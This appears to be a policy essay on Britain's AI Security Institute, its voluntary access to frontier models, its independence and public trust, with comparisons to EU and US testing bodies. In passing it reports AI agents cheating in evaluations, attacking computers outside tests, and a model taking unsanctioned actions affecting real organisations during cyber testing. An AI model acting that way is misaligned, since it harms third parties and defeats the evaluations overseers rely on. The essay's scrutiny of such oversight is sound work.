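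In the first passage, according to the transcript Byrne published, the directors wrote that AI companies' use of AI to build their next models seemed to be speeding up development. They said it was "highly uncertain" how far this would go and whether AI could eventually build more capable AI without human involvement. In the second, they warned that, unless something changed, AI might improve faster than people's "ability to oversee and control" it. They added that this could have significant consequences for harm, and again said they were highly uncertain.

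The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes another passage, in which the directors write that current safety techniques have "significant limitations". They saw no reliable evidence that these techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. The newspaper also attributes to the letter a statement that AI's ability to improve itself without people "has come a lot closer in recent months", but the transcript shows that Burnham said this himself, between the two passages. The misattribution matters a little, because the directors were more careful than the prime minister about how near that prospect was.

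Burnham acted on the warning at once. He called for an international agreement on AI during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies. He also created a cabinet committee on AI, with himself as chair, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). AISI would publish proposals for international standards before the next G20 meeting and offer its expertise to other countries. The Budget had provided another £500 million for AI testing, cyber defence and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, though the announcement did not give AISI's share.

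AISI moved the prime minister faster than most regulators could. It did not need legal powers to do so, because its directors had seen the evidence and Burnham trusted their judgement. He called the institute "a global asset". The directors had told him that existing safety techniques might not be adequate for much more capable systems. He asked the companies developing those systems to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation, but they were still free to refuse both.

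### The case for voluntary standing

Supporters of the present arrangement argue that companies share more with a scientific partner than with an enforcer. An engineer can tell a partner about a weakness that nobody yet understands, because the partner will help to investigate it. If the partner could also fine the company, the company's lawyers would want to read every message first. This worry underlies the Tony Blair Institute's advice against turning AISI into a regulator. OpenAI voluntarily gave AISI unprotected models and prototypes, and it might well have contested a regulator's demand for them.

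Medicines regulators are a strong counterexample to the argument about candour. They have enforcement powers, yet drug companies show them far more than AI companies show AISI, because the companies can't sell a drug otherwise. Companies may confide less in an enforcer, but it can require them to show it the essentials. The 2026 dispute shows that a candid relationship is of limited use to testers who don't have the model. It is a poor test of the argument about candour, because there is no sign that either company held back for fear of British enforcement.

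Dependence on goodwill can also make a tester less candid with everyone else. On 4 August AISI published an account of its tests of Claude Mythos 5. In nine of 43 runs, the model had taken unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Four weeks after AISI's account appeared, Anthropic launched the model's successor, Mythos 5.1, which AISI had not been allowed to see. There is no evidence of retaliation. American policy would explain the decision, and in October Anthropic published its own investigation of the incident alongside one from AISI. But testers who need a company's permission to examine its next model have a reason to understate the problems they find in the current one. AISI does not seem to have done so in August, though it publishes only some of its findings.

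The same dependence affects what companies let others publish. Byrne, questioning Burnham, complained that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence on its use of AI to keep AI safe. Anthropic may have had good security reasons, but in a voluntary system the company has a large say in whether those reasons are good enough.

A second argument is that laws go out of date quickly. In 2023 AISI was asking chatbots microbiology questions. By 2026 it was testing agents that cheated in its evaluations and attacked computers outside them. An act passed in 2023 might have required tests that were soon useless, or applied only to models trained with some fixed amount of computing power. AISI can change its methods without asking Parliament. For example, it stopped allowing internet access by default in its cyber tests after the incident with Mythos 5.

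This justifies leaving test procedures out of an act, but not leaving out a requirement to give access. Parliament could oblige developers to supply their most capable models for testing and let AISI decide how to test them, with ministers updating the definition of "most capable" by regulation. A duty written this way in 2024 would still have made sense in September 2026, when the obstacle was a change in American policy rather than in technology. Voluntary agreements also become outdated, as three memoranda signed in 2025 did not settle what would happen if the White House wanted to test models first.

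Sunak originally argued for waiting because the government did not yet understand the technology well enough to legislate. That argument has also weakened. He set up AISI to supply that understanding, and after three years and dozens of evaluations, ministers can hardly give the same reason unless they think the institute has failed.

Ministers are probably swayed most by the argument that a medium-sized country could lose access to models by legislating. Most leading developers are American, and they could launch late in Britain or not at all. In 2024 Meta withheld a new model from the European Union and blamed unpredictable regulation. The US government might also treat a British testing law as an attack on American companies. On this view, Britain sees models early because it is useful and demands little, and it would be foolish to risk that access.

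But Britain had passed no such law when it lost access in September 2026, so restraint had not protected it. Defenders of restraint can reply that access soon returned, and that the White House might have been less accommodating towards a country threatening American companies with fines. This one episode can't settle the question, because nobody knows how the dispute would have gone if Britain had had a law. The US government's attitude to compulsion was also changing. On 9 October, two days before the *Telegraph*'s report, President Trump's AI task force said that developers must report security incidents, according to The Straits Times. A British duty to report would look less provocative after that.

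How much a law against releasing untested models in Britain would have helped depends on the model. Mythos 5.1 was available only to American organisations, so the law would not have affected its release. Assuming OpenAI and Anthropic sold the models of 22 September in Britain, as they had earlier ones, they would have had to choose between letting AISI test the models and delaying the British launch. They could also have told the White House that British law required the tests, which would have been a stronger justification than wanting to help. But the White House could have imposed export controls, as it did in June, which British law could not have overridden.

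The events of 2026 therefore badly damaged the claim that the voluntary model is reliable, though the argument that it encourages candour largely still holds. One possible compromise is for AISI to keep working by agreement, with a minister holding the power to require access if agreement fails. Companies might be somewhat less candid, knowing that AISI's findings could reach somebody with power over them. But AISI already briefs ministers, and companies have kept talking to it.

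### How much of this reached the public

Most of AISI's successes are things few people would come across, such as a repair to an unreleased model or a tool for programmers. The access dispute was in the news, but mainly in publications such as Politico, the *Financial Times* and Bloomberg, whose readers are more interested in policy and business than most people are.

The directors' letter probably reached a much larger audience, because the prime minister read from it. Burnham also said it was "unbelievable" how quickly AI had grown as a public issue since he took office in July, according to The Straits Times. More people may therefore have been paying attention than during Stone's survey, which found that over half of adults had no view of AISI. That survey ended in December 2025, so it can't show whether the events of 2026 changed anyone's mind.

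The letter and the dispute could have raised or lowered trust in AISI. People who heard the letter may have concluded that the government has capable scientists who are willing to deliver bad news. People who followed the dispute would have learned that those scientists can test a new American model only if its developer, and perhaps the White House, allows it. If legal powers matter to trust, the second group should have become less willing to rely on AISI, even if its opinion of the staff was unchanged. A pollster could test this by repeating Stone's question and asking what respondents had heard about AISI.

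Many people who first heard of AISI in November will have heard of it from a politician. Most people in Stone's survey doubted the government's ability to control AI. Some of them may have taken the warning more seriously because a prime minister delivered it, but others will have wondered whether AISI was speaking for itself or for him.

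## Independence from ministers and companies

When Burnham read out the directors' letter, listeners couldn't easily tell how free those directors were to disagree with him. "Independent" is a vague word, but anyone can easily check who appoints and dismisses a body's head, who sets its budget and remit, who could stop it publishing, and what ties its staff have to the industry. A body may do well on some of these and badly on others. For example, a regulator that ministers cannot control might still have many staff who hope for jobs at the companies it oversees.

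### What ministers control

AISI's first chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, was a "ministerial direct appointee" of the technology secretary, according to DSIT's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* (2024). The current director, Henry de Zoete, took over in August 2026, as UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reports. Trendall's *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role* (2026) says he advised a Conservative education secretary and then Rishi Sunak, before the Labour government hired him in March 2026 to attract investment in technology. No act of Parliament gives either post a fixed term or limits the reasons for removing whoever holds it. The main protection is political, since sacking the head of a safety institute after an unwelcome finding would look very bad.

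Ministers also decide how much money AISI gets. Before it moved to the Cabinet Office, AISI said it had £66 million a year in funding and "long-term resourcing commitments", but a later government could withdraw those commitments.

The clearest evidence of ministerial control concerns the Institute's remit. In February 2025 Kyle (2025), then technology secretary, wrote to the chair of the Commons science committee that he had "instructed the Institute" to take a leading role in testing open and closed models from any source. He had also set up a team within it to study criminal misuse of AI, and he ruled out work on bias or freedom of speech. These choices were reasonable, but they show that a minister can add or remove a subject by writing a letter, and a successor could as easily drop a subject that a trading partner objected to.

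AISI publishes research under its own name, and there seems to be no publicly known case of a minister suppressing its findings, though a successful suppression would stay hidden. AISI has no legal right to publish, unlike the Office for Budget Responsibility, whose forecasts the law protects. The directors' letter of November 2026 became public because Burnham decided to release it. If he had kept it private, the directors would have had to stay silent or quarrel publicly with the prime minister.

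### AISI's new neighbours

In July 2026 Burnham broke up DSIT and moved AISI to the centre of government. The Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) places AISI in the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, which also contains 10 Downing Street. On 30 November, the page of AISI's website carrying the directors' letter still described the institute as part of DSIT, which would have misled anyone checking who controlled it.

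The same office houses a new AI Taskforce, which is meant to increase economic growth and the public sector's use of AI. Narayan, the AI minister, leads it. According to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026), its senior official is Ollie Ilott, who was the founding director of AISI. Jade Leung is both vice-chair of AISI and security adviser to the Taskforce. According to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), she was both AISI's chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser until the end of September.

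The same small group of people therefore promotes AI and checks it for danger. This was true even before the move, when Ilott's responsibilities at DSIT covered both "AI opportunities" and AISI, according to the UK government's *Interim Director General, Artificial Intelligence*. One advantage of the overlap is that people who understand the dangers are present when officials plan to put AI into hospitals. But an official who is about to announce a large investment by an AI company won't want to receive a damning report on its latest model in the same week.

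The government is also a customer of the companies whose models AISI tests. Thian notes in *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* that Britain signed an agreement with Anthropic to explore using its AI in public services around the time Kyle renamed the institute. A department that has built a service on a company's model has reason to hope testers find nothing wrong with the model.

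### Ties to the industry

Several of AISI's leaders came from the companies it tests. Leung led the governance team at OpenAI. Geoffrey Irving and Chris Summerfield, who were AISI's chief scientist and research director before the 2026 changes, had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford University. A testing body can hardly avoid hiring such people, since few others know how the models work. Former employees do not necessarily favour their old employer, and some people leave a company because they think it is careless. Owning shares in a company or hoping to work there is more worrying, because it gives someone a current reason to be lenient.

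Hogarth's case shows how a government can handle an official's shareholdings. When a House of Lords committee chair asked in September 2023 about his possible conflicts of interest, the permanent secretary of DSIT replied that the agreement with him was "commercially sensitive" and offered only a summary. The UK government later published the main terms. Hogarth had sold his holdings in the AI companies Anthropic, Conjecture and Lakera. He had also sold his stake in Faculty, although the agreement did not require it. That was wise, because Faculty later tested models with AISI. The sale price was based on the date he became chair, so he could not profit from any later rise in value. These terms were strict, but until the government published them, the public had to rely on the department's account.

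De Zoete's investments raise a similar question. In March 2026 he described himself as an investor in over a hundred start-ups. Many may have nothing to do with AI, but a published list of the stakes he still holds, and of the decisions he stays out of because of them, would let people judge for themselves.

Matt Clifford, a technology investor who advised Keir Starmer on AI, has attracted more criticism. Democracy for Sale's *Starmer's top AI advisor did not declare role at Hakluyt* reports that he did not declare a role at an AI investment fund. He had direct shareholdings in 43 companies, including Faculty, and ministers had appointed him to the boards of AISI and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds ambitious science. In 2026 he took a global lobbying job at Anthropic and planned to stay on as ARIA's chair. The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over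 his Anthropic job* reports that the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee called this "a clear conflict of interest" and that he resigned, but agreed to remain until 6 November while ministers looked for a successor. The dispute was about ARIA, but most people have no clear idea of what either agency does, so a scandal at one could easily damage the other.

### What the public suspects

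Among Diffusion's respondents, 80% did not trust the government to control AI, including 48% who chose "not at all", the strongest option. Only 18% expressed any trust. About 30% of people from ethnic minorities trusted the government on AI, compared with 16% of White British respondents. Global Government Forum reports that 84% of respondents to the Ada Lovelace Institute's September 2025 poll were concerned that the government would put "the needs of the technology sector ahead of the public" when regulating AI.

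Rory, an NHS clinician in one of Stone's focus groups, said Labour's position on AI "was written by the tech industry that they're regulating". Nita, a civil servant who also took part, said the government's advisory bodies on AI were "heavily populated with people from the frontier labs", along with former lab staff and members of think tanks the labs funded. The careers of AISI's leaders partly support her claim. She may be well informed, but she isn't a typical voter, and Stone associates this complaint mainly with his groups of professionals.

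Stone's survey doesn't support his conclusion that people think the government is competent enough to act. It asked whether people trusted the government "to be able to control AI", which is at least partly a question about competence, and four in five said no. In his view, people fear only that the industry has too much influence over the government. Some of those who said no may fear this, but others may think that ministers don't understand the technology or that no government could control it. People who simply disliked the government of the day could also have said no.

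The 84% figure is better evidence about capture because respondents were asked about it directly. But they were asked whether they were concerned, and people can be concerned that capture might happen without believing that it has. The wording also suggested the idea to respondents. A fairer question would be whose interests the government mostly serves when it makes decisions about AI, with companies and the public as two of several possible answers.

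### Why new powers could reduce trust

Most people want the government to have powers over AI companies, but most doubt it would use those powers well. If they see AISI as part of the government, giving it more power could make them trust it less. At present, the worst a biased AISI could do is give bad advice. If it could block a model's release, ministers would have much more reason to interfere with it, and companies would have more reason to lobby ministers.

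If AISI had held such a power in September 2026, when Narayan was trying to persuade the White House to restore the institute's access to American models, American officials could have asked for quick approval of a particular model in return. Even if ministers had refused, a sceptical voter would have had good reason to wonder whether the next approval was part of a deal.

Statutory powers could also make AISI seem more independent of AI companies. If AISI stopped a large company from releasing a profitable model, anyone who thinks the government is too close to AI companies would have to reconsider. Using a power against a company is among the most convincing ways to show independence from it, but it shows much less about independence from ministers, who might have wanted the company punished for their own reasons. New powers could therefore reduce suspicion of company influence while increasing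 suspicion of ministerial influence, and existing polls don't show which effect would be larger.

### What an arm's-length regulator would change

The usual way to secure independence is to give the powers to a regulator at arm's length from ministers, as AISI would have been under the law Kyle promised in 2024. The table lists what an act could require and which problems it would leave unsolved.

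| Part of independence | What an act could require | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Head | A fixed term, with dismissal only for listed reasons | Ministers would probably still choose the candidates |
| Budget | Funding for several years, or fees from developers | The Treasury could cut the next settlement, and fees would make the body depend on companies |
| Remit | Duties that ministers cannot change by letter | A government with a majority could amend the act |
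| Publication | A right to publish without approval | Exceptions for security, which somebody would have to interpret |
| Ties to industry | A public register of interests, and a delay before staff join a developer | Most of the best candidates would still come from developers |

Stone says the public wants leaders "willing to act at arm's length from the industry". An arm's-length body, however, is separate from ministers, which does not make it independent of companies. It could even be easier for companies to capture, because it would deal with the same few developers every week and have no minister worrying about how that looked to voters. The last row of the table matters most for Rory and Nita's complaint, and ministers could do much of what it requires without creating a new body.

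The proposal also assumes that people would notice AISI's independence. Voters who cannot say what AISI is are unlikely to know whether its chair has a fixed term. The word "independent" in the name might reassure them anyway, but they would then be trusting only the name. They would probably learn more from seeing a regulator publicly rebuke a minister and its head keep the job.

### What AISI publishes and what it tells companies

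Openness is a separate source of confidence. Independence does not guarantee it, and a body under a minister's control can still publish almost everything. People who doubt that any official body is truly independent may value published evidence more than legal guarantees, because other experts can check the evidence.

AISI publishes a fair amount about what AI models in general can do. It reported in 2026 that leading open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. By its estimate, the gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. It has also published a large study of AI persuasion in the journal *Science*. AISI gives companies more specific findings, such as the dozen or more reports it sent OpenAI on weaknesses in the company's safeguards. The public mostly learns of such work in summary. For example, Cavanaugh and Camilleri,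 citing DSIT's annual report, write that AISI has found "dozens of vulnerabilities" before models were released.

There are good reasons for this difference. A working method for bypassing a model's safeguards would help criminals as well as researchers, and the details of a test for biological weapons skills might amount to instructions. Companies also won't show AISI an unreleased product if their rivals can soon read about it.

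These reasons justify withholding only how an attack works, and often only until the company has fixed the problem. Security researchers who find a flaw in ordinary software commonly tell its maker in private, allow a fixed time for repairs and then publish. There is no obvious security reason to hide which models AISI has tested, whether it tested them before release, how long it had, or whether the company dealt with what it found. If AISI had published a regularly updated list of these facts, the public could have seen in September 2026 that Claude Mythos 5.1 was missing, instead of waiting for a newspaper to report it. Companies might object to a list that embarrassed them, and AISI has to take such objections seriously while it depends on their consent.

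AISI has been fairly open about its own mistakes. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, told Parliament about a series of cases in which AI agents had gone beyond what their operators intended, including one that AISI had itself reported. AISI was slower to make time for MPs. On 7 September 2026 the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to de Zoete that it had asked for a meeting in July and waited almost two months for a reply, which offered a date when the committee's members were away. De Zoete had only just started and the institute had just changed departments, so the delay may have been due to disorganisation. AISI gave evidence in October, but the delay still matters because most citizens rely on people such as these MPs to question AISI for them.

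### From "safety" to "security"

Kyle announced the name change at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. In his letter to the committee, he said the new name matched "public expectations of an organisation like the Institute" and better reflected the institute's focus on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. In its press release, reprinted in ADS's *UK AI Security Institute established*, the government promised that the change would "boost public confidence in AI" and so encourage people to use it.

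After the name change, AISI went on studying whether AI systems behave as intended and how people can keep control of them. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had put both safety and security within the institute's scope in 2023. The main change to its work was that it no longer focused on bias, which Kyle left to other government programmes. The Register, a technology news site that Thian quotes, joked that people could enjoy their "biased, racist AI" as long as they didn't use it for terrorism or sex crimes.

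Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the technology industry, welcomed the possibility that AISI would examine the dangers of using advanced AI in defence. But she warned that "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" in the name of security could clear systems for military use before they were ready, and she wanted evaluations to be "insulated from industry partnerships". Her warning is more about the testers' independence than what they are called, because a government that is keen to put AI into its armed forces wants the tests to go well.

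Later that year AISI hired Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, as interim director. MLex's *UK AI Security Institute appoints intelligence agency official as director* presented the appointment as another step away from safety. It is weak evidence of that, because Beaumont served only until de Zoete took over, then returned to GCHQ.

The American government went further. Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". That June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He said that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, and that the new centre would help American companies innovate. It would still test models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological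 weapons, but would also oppose foreign rules that burdened American companies. Unlike the name Kyle chose, the new American name does not suggest a body that protects people, and a trade association could use it.

No poll shows whether either change affected public opinion. Diffusion asked about the "AI Security Institute" ten months after the British change, and there is no comparable earlier rating under the old name. A split-sample experiment with the two names could still test for an effect.

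Kyle offered no evidence for his claim about public expectations, but Diffusion's survey gives it some support. Respondents rated their concern about fourteen possible effects of AI. The share who were extremely concerned was 34% for threats to children's safety and 30% for biological weapons, compared with 17% for AI reinforcing existing biases. The two greatest worries, though, were fake photographs and videos (51%) and loss of privacy (36%), which Kyle's priorities cover only in part. People's fears about AI also don't show what they would want this institute to do.

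### The case for staying inside government

Full independence could slow AISI's cooperation with GCHQ, which includes the National Cyber Security Centre, and with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. AISI relies on both for secret information and expertise. Intelligence agencies share most readily with colleagues they know. They can work with outsiders who have security clearance, as they do with Britain's nuclear regulator, so independence need not end this cooperation. But a quick conversation between officials might become a formal request that takes a month. Such a delay would be harmful during incidents involving AI agents, which the Cabinet Office warns could unfold faster than the emergencies governments usually plan for. AISI and the cyber security centre are now working out how to respond to these incidents.

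AISI might also lose the influence that led Burnham to act on its directors' letter within a day. An outside body can write to a prime minister too, but ministers tend to treat outsiders as critics to be answered. Insiders, however, may soften a warning to keep being heard. The directors' letter was blunt enough to suggest that they had not softened it, though only ministers and officials know what AISI's other advice was like.

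Independence could also weaken democratic control. Ministers have to defend their decisions in Parliament and at elections, but businesses could not vote out an independent regulator that blocked a model thousands of them relied on. Independent bodies can also answer to Parliament, and an act could require AISI to appear before committees, which might have prevented MPs' two-month wait for a reply. But MPs cannot easily reverse a regulator's decision, and the business committee wanted the government, rather than testers, to decide how much risk to accept.

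Parliament could protect AISI's findings while leaving ministers the power to restrict a model. An act could give AISI's director a fixed term and a right to publish, with a narrow exception for security. Staff could keep their close ties to the intelligence agencies and their access to the prime minister. Politicians, whom most people don't trust to control AI, would still make the final decision, but a minister who ignored a published warning would have to explain why to the public.

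## Institutes in other countries

Other governments have combined testing and legal powers differently. The European AI Office can demand access to a model and seek a fine if the developer refuses. American testers examine models by agreement with developers, as AISI does, but in June 2026 their parent department forced a company to withdraw two models. South Korea's institute is established in law, but a minister holds the legal powers.

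The table compares eight bodies. AISI seems to be the only one with a published trust rating of its own, so for the others the last column shows how many people trust the country, its government or the EU to regulate AI.

| Body | Legal basis | Parent body and independence | Powers over developers | Budget and staff | Publication | Public trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK: AISI | Ministers' decision | Cabinet Office; ministers set its remit | None | £66m a year; over 100 technical staff | Some findings | Net favourability −8 |
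| EU: AI Office | Commission decision, with powers from the AI Act | Part of the European Commission | Documents, evaluations, withdrawal of models, fines | Over 125 staff in 2025 | Mostly guidance | 53% trust the EU on AI |
| US: CAISI | Commerce secretary's decision | Commerce Department; staff informally report to the White House | None | $10m a year | Stopped in 2026 | 44% trust the US on AI |
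| South Korea: AI Safety Institute | AI Basic Act | State research institute | None; a minister holds them | About 30 staff planned at launch | Research and guidance | No comparable figure |
| Japan: AI Safety Institute | Government decision | State technology agency | None | About 30 staff, with growth planned | Guides for testers | No comparable figure |
| Singapore: AI Safety Institute | Government designation | University research centre | None | S$50m for the centre | Research and joint tests | 81% trust the government on AI |
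| Canada: AI Safety Institute | Government decision | Industry department | None | C$50m over five years | Research | No comparable figure |
| Australia: AI Safety Institute | Government decision | Industry department | None | A$29.9m to set it up | Advice and guidance | No comparable figure |

### What the European AI Office can do

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives the European Commission powers over advanced models. The Commission, the EU's executive, uses these powers through its AI Office. National authorities police most other uses of AI. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) calls this arrangement a hybrid model.

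The act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based. Developers of the most advanced models have extra duties. According to the European Commission, they must notify it when they know they are developing such a model, and must assess and reduce "systemic risks" (dangers that could do serious harm across the EU). They must also report serious incidents.

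*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) explains how the office can put increasing pressure on a company. The office can first demand technical documents, reports on a model and summaries of its training data. If these don't show whether the company is obeying the law, the office can evaluate the model. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the AI Act's panel of independent scientists.

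To evaluate a model, the Commission can appoint outside experts and request access to it, including its source code. *Article 92*, in the European Commission's online edition of the act, requires each request to state its legal basis and purpose, a deadline, and the fines for refusing. The office must consult a board of national representatives before it evaluates a model, and it may first talk to the company about the company's own tests and safeguards.

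Under *Article 93*, the European Commission can require a company to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation raises serious concern about it. The strongest measures are restricting a model's availability, withdrawing it and recalling it. A company may instead offer to fix the problem, and the Commission can make that promise legally binding.

The Commission can fine a company that intentionally or negligently breaks these rules up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1% for withholding information or access, but ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* sets the 3% maximum for those offences too. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3% would be more than €9 billion.

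Unlike AISI, the AI Office can therefore insist on access. But the act does not require a company to wait for an evaluation before releasing a model, and the office has no routine test that every new model must pass, so Europeans cannot assume that it has checked every chatbot.

### Europe's first months of enforcement

Developers' duties began on 2 August 2025. The Commission's powers to enforce them took effect on 2 August 2026, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) confirms. Companies have until August 2027 to make models that were on sale before August 2025 comply.

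The date did not change even though the EU was amending the act. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes that would delay many of the rules on high-risk uses of AI. Christoph noted in May 2026 that this delay did not affect the powers over general-purpose models. The Commission's consolidated text of 27 July 2026 shows no change to the article on evaluations. The proposal added to the office's work by making it the only supervisor of AI systems whose developer also made the underlying model.

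No fine or forced withdrawal under these powers seems to have become public so far. This is only weak evidence that the office is reluctant to use them, because it can ask for documents without announcing it, and large cases take time. The Commission also took time to issue fines under the Digital Services Act, which covers large online platforms. It opened a case against the social network X within months of gaining its enforcement powers under that act in 2023, but fined nobody in the first year. It fined X €120 million in December 2025.

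The AI Office may be slower still. Christoph says that the unit responsible for the riskiest models is small and that few outside experts are qualified to evaluate them. He cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The office could therefore have strong powers and still rely heavily on what companies choose to tell it.

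The EU AI Office also relies on a voluntary code of practice, which sets out ways for companies to meet their duties. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed it, but Meta did not. The European Commission has said it will place more trust in companies that sign, and that others can expect more requests for information. Because companies know what the office can do to those that ignore the law, its informal requests carry more weight than AISI's.

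Ordinary Europeans will see little of this. The office can evaluate a model, but the article that gives it this power does not require it to publish the results. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) is for businesses that build products on somebody else's model, and citizens have to complain to national authorities instead. The powers are four months old and have produced no famous case, so few people can have formed an opinion of them yet.

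### American testing by agreement

American testing of advanced models is officially voluntary, but *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) argues that the Trump administration has created a licensing system in practice. CAISI, the testing body, has no power to license anything. It sits within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department.

In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, having already renegotiated earlier ones with other developers. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including evaluations of models that were still unreleased. Developers often gave it versions with safeguards weakened or removed. Experts from other parts of government could take part, and the agreements allowed testing in classified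 settings. In these respects, CAISI's work resembled AISI's.

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. It told officials to design a "voluntary framework" for developers to show the government new models up to 30 days before release. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gives the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications and protects government networks, the main decision of which models are powerful enough to be covered, based on classified tests of their hacking ability.

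By its own terms, the order creates no compulsory licensing. Just Security points out that the order could not lawfully have imposed it, because it named no existing statute that allowed licensing and Congress had passed no new one.

Ten days later, on 12 June, the government showed it had another way to stop a model. It ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those living in America and those working for Anthropic. In response, the company switched off both models for everyone.

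According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government's letter gave no details of its concern. Anthropic understood that officials had heard of a way around Fable's safeguards. It said the method revealed only minor, known software flaws, which other public models could also find. It said the US government and AISI had both helped test Fable's safeguards before launch by attacking them. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the danger, but the government published neither the order nor its own account. Conner dates the models' return to 1 July.

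Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* identifies a 2018 act on export controls as the most likely legal basis for the directive. The act lets the Commerce Department tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for activities that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department had often used such letters to restrict sales of computer chips to China, but never on this scale.

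If that analysis is right, the department used a statutory power that Congress had not designed for testing AI. The European law requires officials to give a company their reasons when they demand access to its model. The American letter seems to have contained very little that Anthropic could respond to, although it cut off hundreds of millions of people from two products. Anthropic said it wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models, but through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

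On 26 June, OpenAI announced that, at the government's request, it would first release its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners. The government approved a wider launch on 8 July, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The think tank, which usually sides with the Democrats, argues that what happened to Anthropic made any later request hard to refuse. Conner also wrote this article, so it does not independently support his article in *Lawfare*.

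"Licensing system" describes the companies' position fairly well, because a developer that has seen the government remove a rival's models has good reason to ask permission, whether or not the law requires it. The White House's later request to keep new models from British testers carried the same implied threat. The term is still slightly too strong, because a licensing authority normally applies known rules to every product, while here the government intervened in particular releases.

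### What secrecy does to public confidence

The government completed its voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reports that companies including Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic travelled to Washington to review a draft. She suggests that the secrecy may not inspire confidence, especially since models from OpenAI and Anthropic had recently hacked into other organisations. The framework was still secret on 10 September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and in mid-October, when Conner wrote for *Lawfare*.

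Londoño (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues in *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* that the purpose of evaluating models is to build public trust, and that a hidden process cannot do this. He overstates the purpose, because a secret test can still lead a company to repair a weakness. But he is right that such a test gives the public no reason for confidence. If the criteria are secret, neither the public nor the independent experts they might otherwise rely on can judge whether a model deserved to pass.

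Secrecy also makes every decision look suspicious. People may think the government approved a model because the company has friends in the White House, or blocked it because the company has enemies there. Anthropic, for example, had been in a legal fight with the Defense Department since February. The public evidence doesn't show whether officials had a sound reason for the June order or were punishing the company.

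Londoño accepts that some details of the tests must stay secret, but he objects to hiding things like the definition of a covered model and the general criteria for judging one. The definition might be sensitive if it revealed which hacking skills most worried the NSA, but officials could give a general version.

People often accept secret work by intelligence agencies because elected politicians can examine it for them. In this case, even some of those politicians lacked basic information. A letter published in August by Senator Schiff's office (2026) asked the administration to explain its standards for restricting models, with a classified annex if necessary. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions on a model, with compulsory disclosure and a right to go to court. A judge could then examine the secret evidence, and citizens could rely on the judge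 instead of the president.

These arguments come from commentators and politicians. No poll seems to have tested how the secrecy affects public opinion, and most Americans have probably never heard of the framework. The secrecy may therefore have had little effect on general trust so far. It would matter much more after a disaster, when people would want to know whether the government had tested the model and what it had found.

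CAISI became less visible. A week after the June order, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that officials had told it to pause its public reports, according to Gizmodo. In a letter to the White House, the Republican senator Ted Budd asked for the reports to continue and praised CAISI for exposing security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek (Senator Budd's office, 2026). Those reports may well be accurate, but publishing mainly about foreign rivals won't convince sceptics that CAISI would be equally frank about an American company.

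By November CAISI had still not resumed publishing, and its new name included the words "Super Intelligence". ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that CAISI's annual budget was about an eighth of AISI's. The government had hired and fired one director within days in April, and the next resigned after a few months. Officials had recently asked staff to report informally to the White House, according to two former government officials.

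Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI staff to the White House because of poor coordination with the Commerce Department. ABC News notes that some people think the move could bring the testers more attention and money. Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the industry. AISI's move to the Cabinet Office carries a similar risk, but AISI still publishes, so outsiders have some chance of noticing a change.

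### South Korea's institute in law

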